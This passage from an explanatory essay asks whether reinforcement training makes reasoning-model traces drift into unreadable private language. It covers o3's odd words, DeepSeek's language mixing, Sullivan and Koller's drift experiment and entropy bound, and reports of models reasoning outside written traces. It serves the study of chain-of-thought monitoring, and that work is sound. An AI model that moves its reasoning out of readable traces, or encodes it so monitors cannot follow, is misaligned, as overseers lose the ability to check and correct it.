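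DeepSeek's work on R1-Zero, an early model, supports this view. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. When DeepSeek rewarded a model for keeping to one language, its performance fell slightly. 1a3orn takes this as evidence that drift isn't the whole explanation, because if the new wording were no better than English, giving it up shouldn't hurt performance. But the reward targeted language mixing, so the result may be weak evidence about words like "marinade".

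The sceptics think o3 is an exception. In nostalgebraist's experience, R1's traces are usually fluent throughout on questions where o3's soon become incoherent. Models from several other companies are more capable than o3 and still write readable traces. 1a3orn also doubts that a model would gain much from a private code. English already distinguishes a "robust" plan from a "reasonable" one, so a model can express such a difference using the words' ordinary meanings.

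A shorthand that looks new can also turn out to be a human one. DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning becomes more clipped as it goes on, with names abbreviated. But "Dg" takes two tokens where "Dog" takes one, and one abbreviated passage took 92 tokens when the full words would have taken 89. The model also mixes in Chinese words, occasionally with mistakes that people make when they type Chinese by sound. A shorthand invented for efficiency should save tokens, so the model was probably imitating people's rough notes.

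Each side can explain away much of the other's evidence. Anthropic's Claude models write clear traces, which the sceptics attribute to a good starting point. Schoen thinks the clarity comes from training that affected the traces, and Anthropic has disclosed that graders accidentally saw the reasoning of several Claude models during part of their training. The sceptics reply that the theory can't be tested if every readable trace counts as a sign of hidden pressure. They also point out that, by Schoen's own account, training directly on o3's traces made those traces harder to read.

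Answering the question requires an experiment in which the researchers control the training. Sullivan and Koller ran one with small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, using school-level mathematics problems. They trained some copies to imitate worked solutions and rewarded others for correct answers. They then gave part of each trace to other small models, which predicted the answer it was leading to.

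Llama and Gemma wrote traces that were harder to follow after training by reward than after training by imitation, even at similar accuracy. For Qwen, the difference was almost zero. Before training, Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, although it often kept writing after giving its answer. Llama and Gemma could solve at most 8%, so they had much more to learn. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems, not when it can rely on what it already does. If so, both sides could be right about different cases.

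Separate training runs also drifted in different directions. Copies of Llama and Gemma trained by reward had more trouble following one another's traces than copies trained by imitation. A developer therefore can't assume that a similar model can read a drifted trace. However, the models were tiny, the experiment used only one set of problems, and the style of human solutions may have been more familiar to the models reading the traces.

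Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn, but this result matters less for readability than it may seem. They measure drift with the relative entropy that Cachin used, averaged over questions. Here P is the probability that a person would write a given reasoning trace and answer, and Q is the probability that the model would.

Suppose people answer a certain kind of question correctly 80% of the time, and a model does so 99.9% of the time. However clearly it writes, its drift is at least

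0.8 ln(0.8/0.999) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.001) ≈ 0.88 nats

At 99.9999% accuracy, the minimum is 2.26 nats, and it keeps growing as accuracy approaches 100%. By this measure, a model drifts just by making fewer mistakes than people do. Sullivan and Koller argue that if a model wrote a typical human mistake and then gave the right answer, its reasoning would no longer mean what it appears to mean. That is true, but a model could also avoid the mistake and explain itself in plain English. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested whether keeping traces readable reduces accuracy.

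Evidence from larger models is mixed. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models partial traces from 12 open models and recorded how often the traces led them to the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. But Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were among the most accurate and ranked first and third for helpfulness. A trace can also be unhelpful because it skips steps that a strong model doesn't need to write down, even if every word has its normal meaning.

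Odd wording also appears outside reasoning traces. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that leading models overuse rare word sequences and verbs made from nouns when writing to users. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Claude, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Developers train models on how their answers read, so strange language can't come only from a lack of pressure on wording.

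### Newer models

METR's published traces from the later models GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain some of the same strange words as o3's, including "illusions" and "marinade". OpenAI may have trained these models on o3's traces or built them on the same base model, so the overlap is weak evidence that such words arise independently. Similar words in an unrelated model would be much stronger evidence.

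Apollo found that 0.55% of reasoning tokens from GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from early 2026, were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. These words often made sense as replacements for English ones, so a monitor could translate them. They were more common when the model's reasoning had degenerated into loops.

According to a September 2026 report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it reason outside the usual sequence of written steps. Astra did well on mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. If a later model's traces don't contain the word "marinade", its reasoning may have become clearer, or the part that o3 would have garbled may no longer be in the trace.
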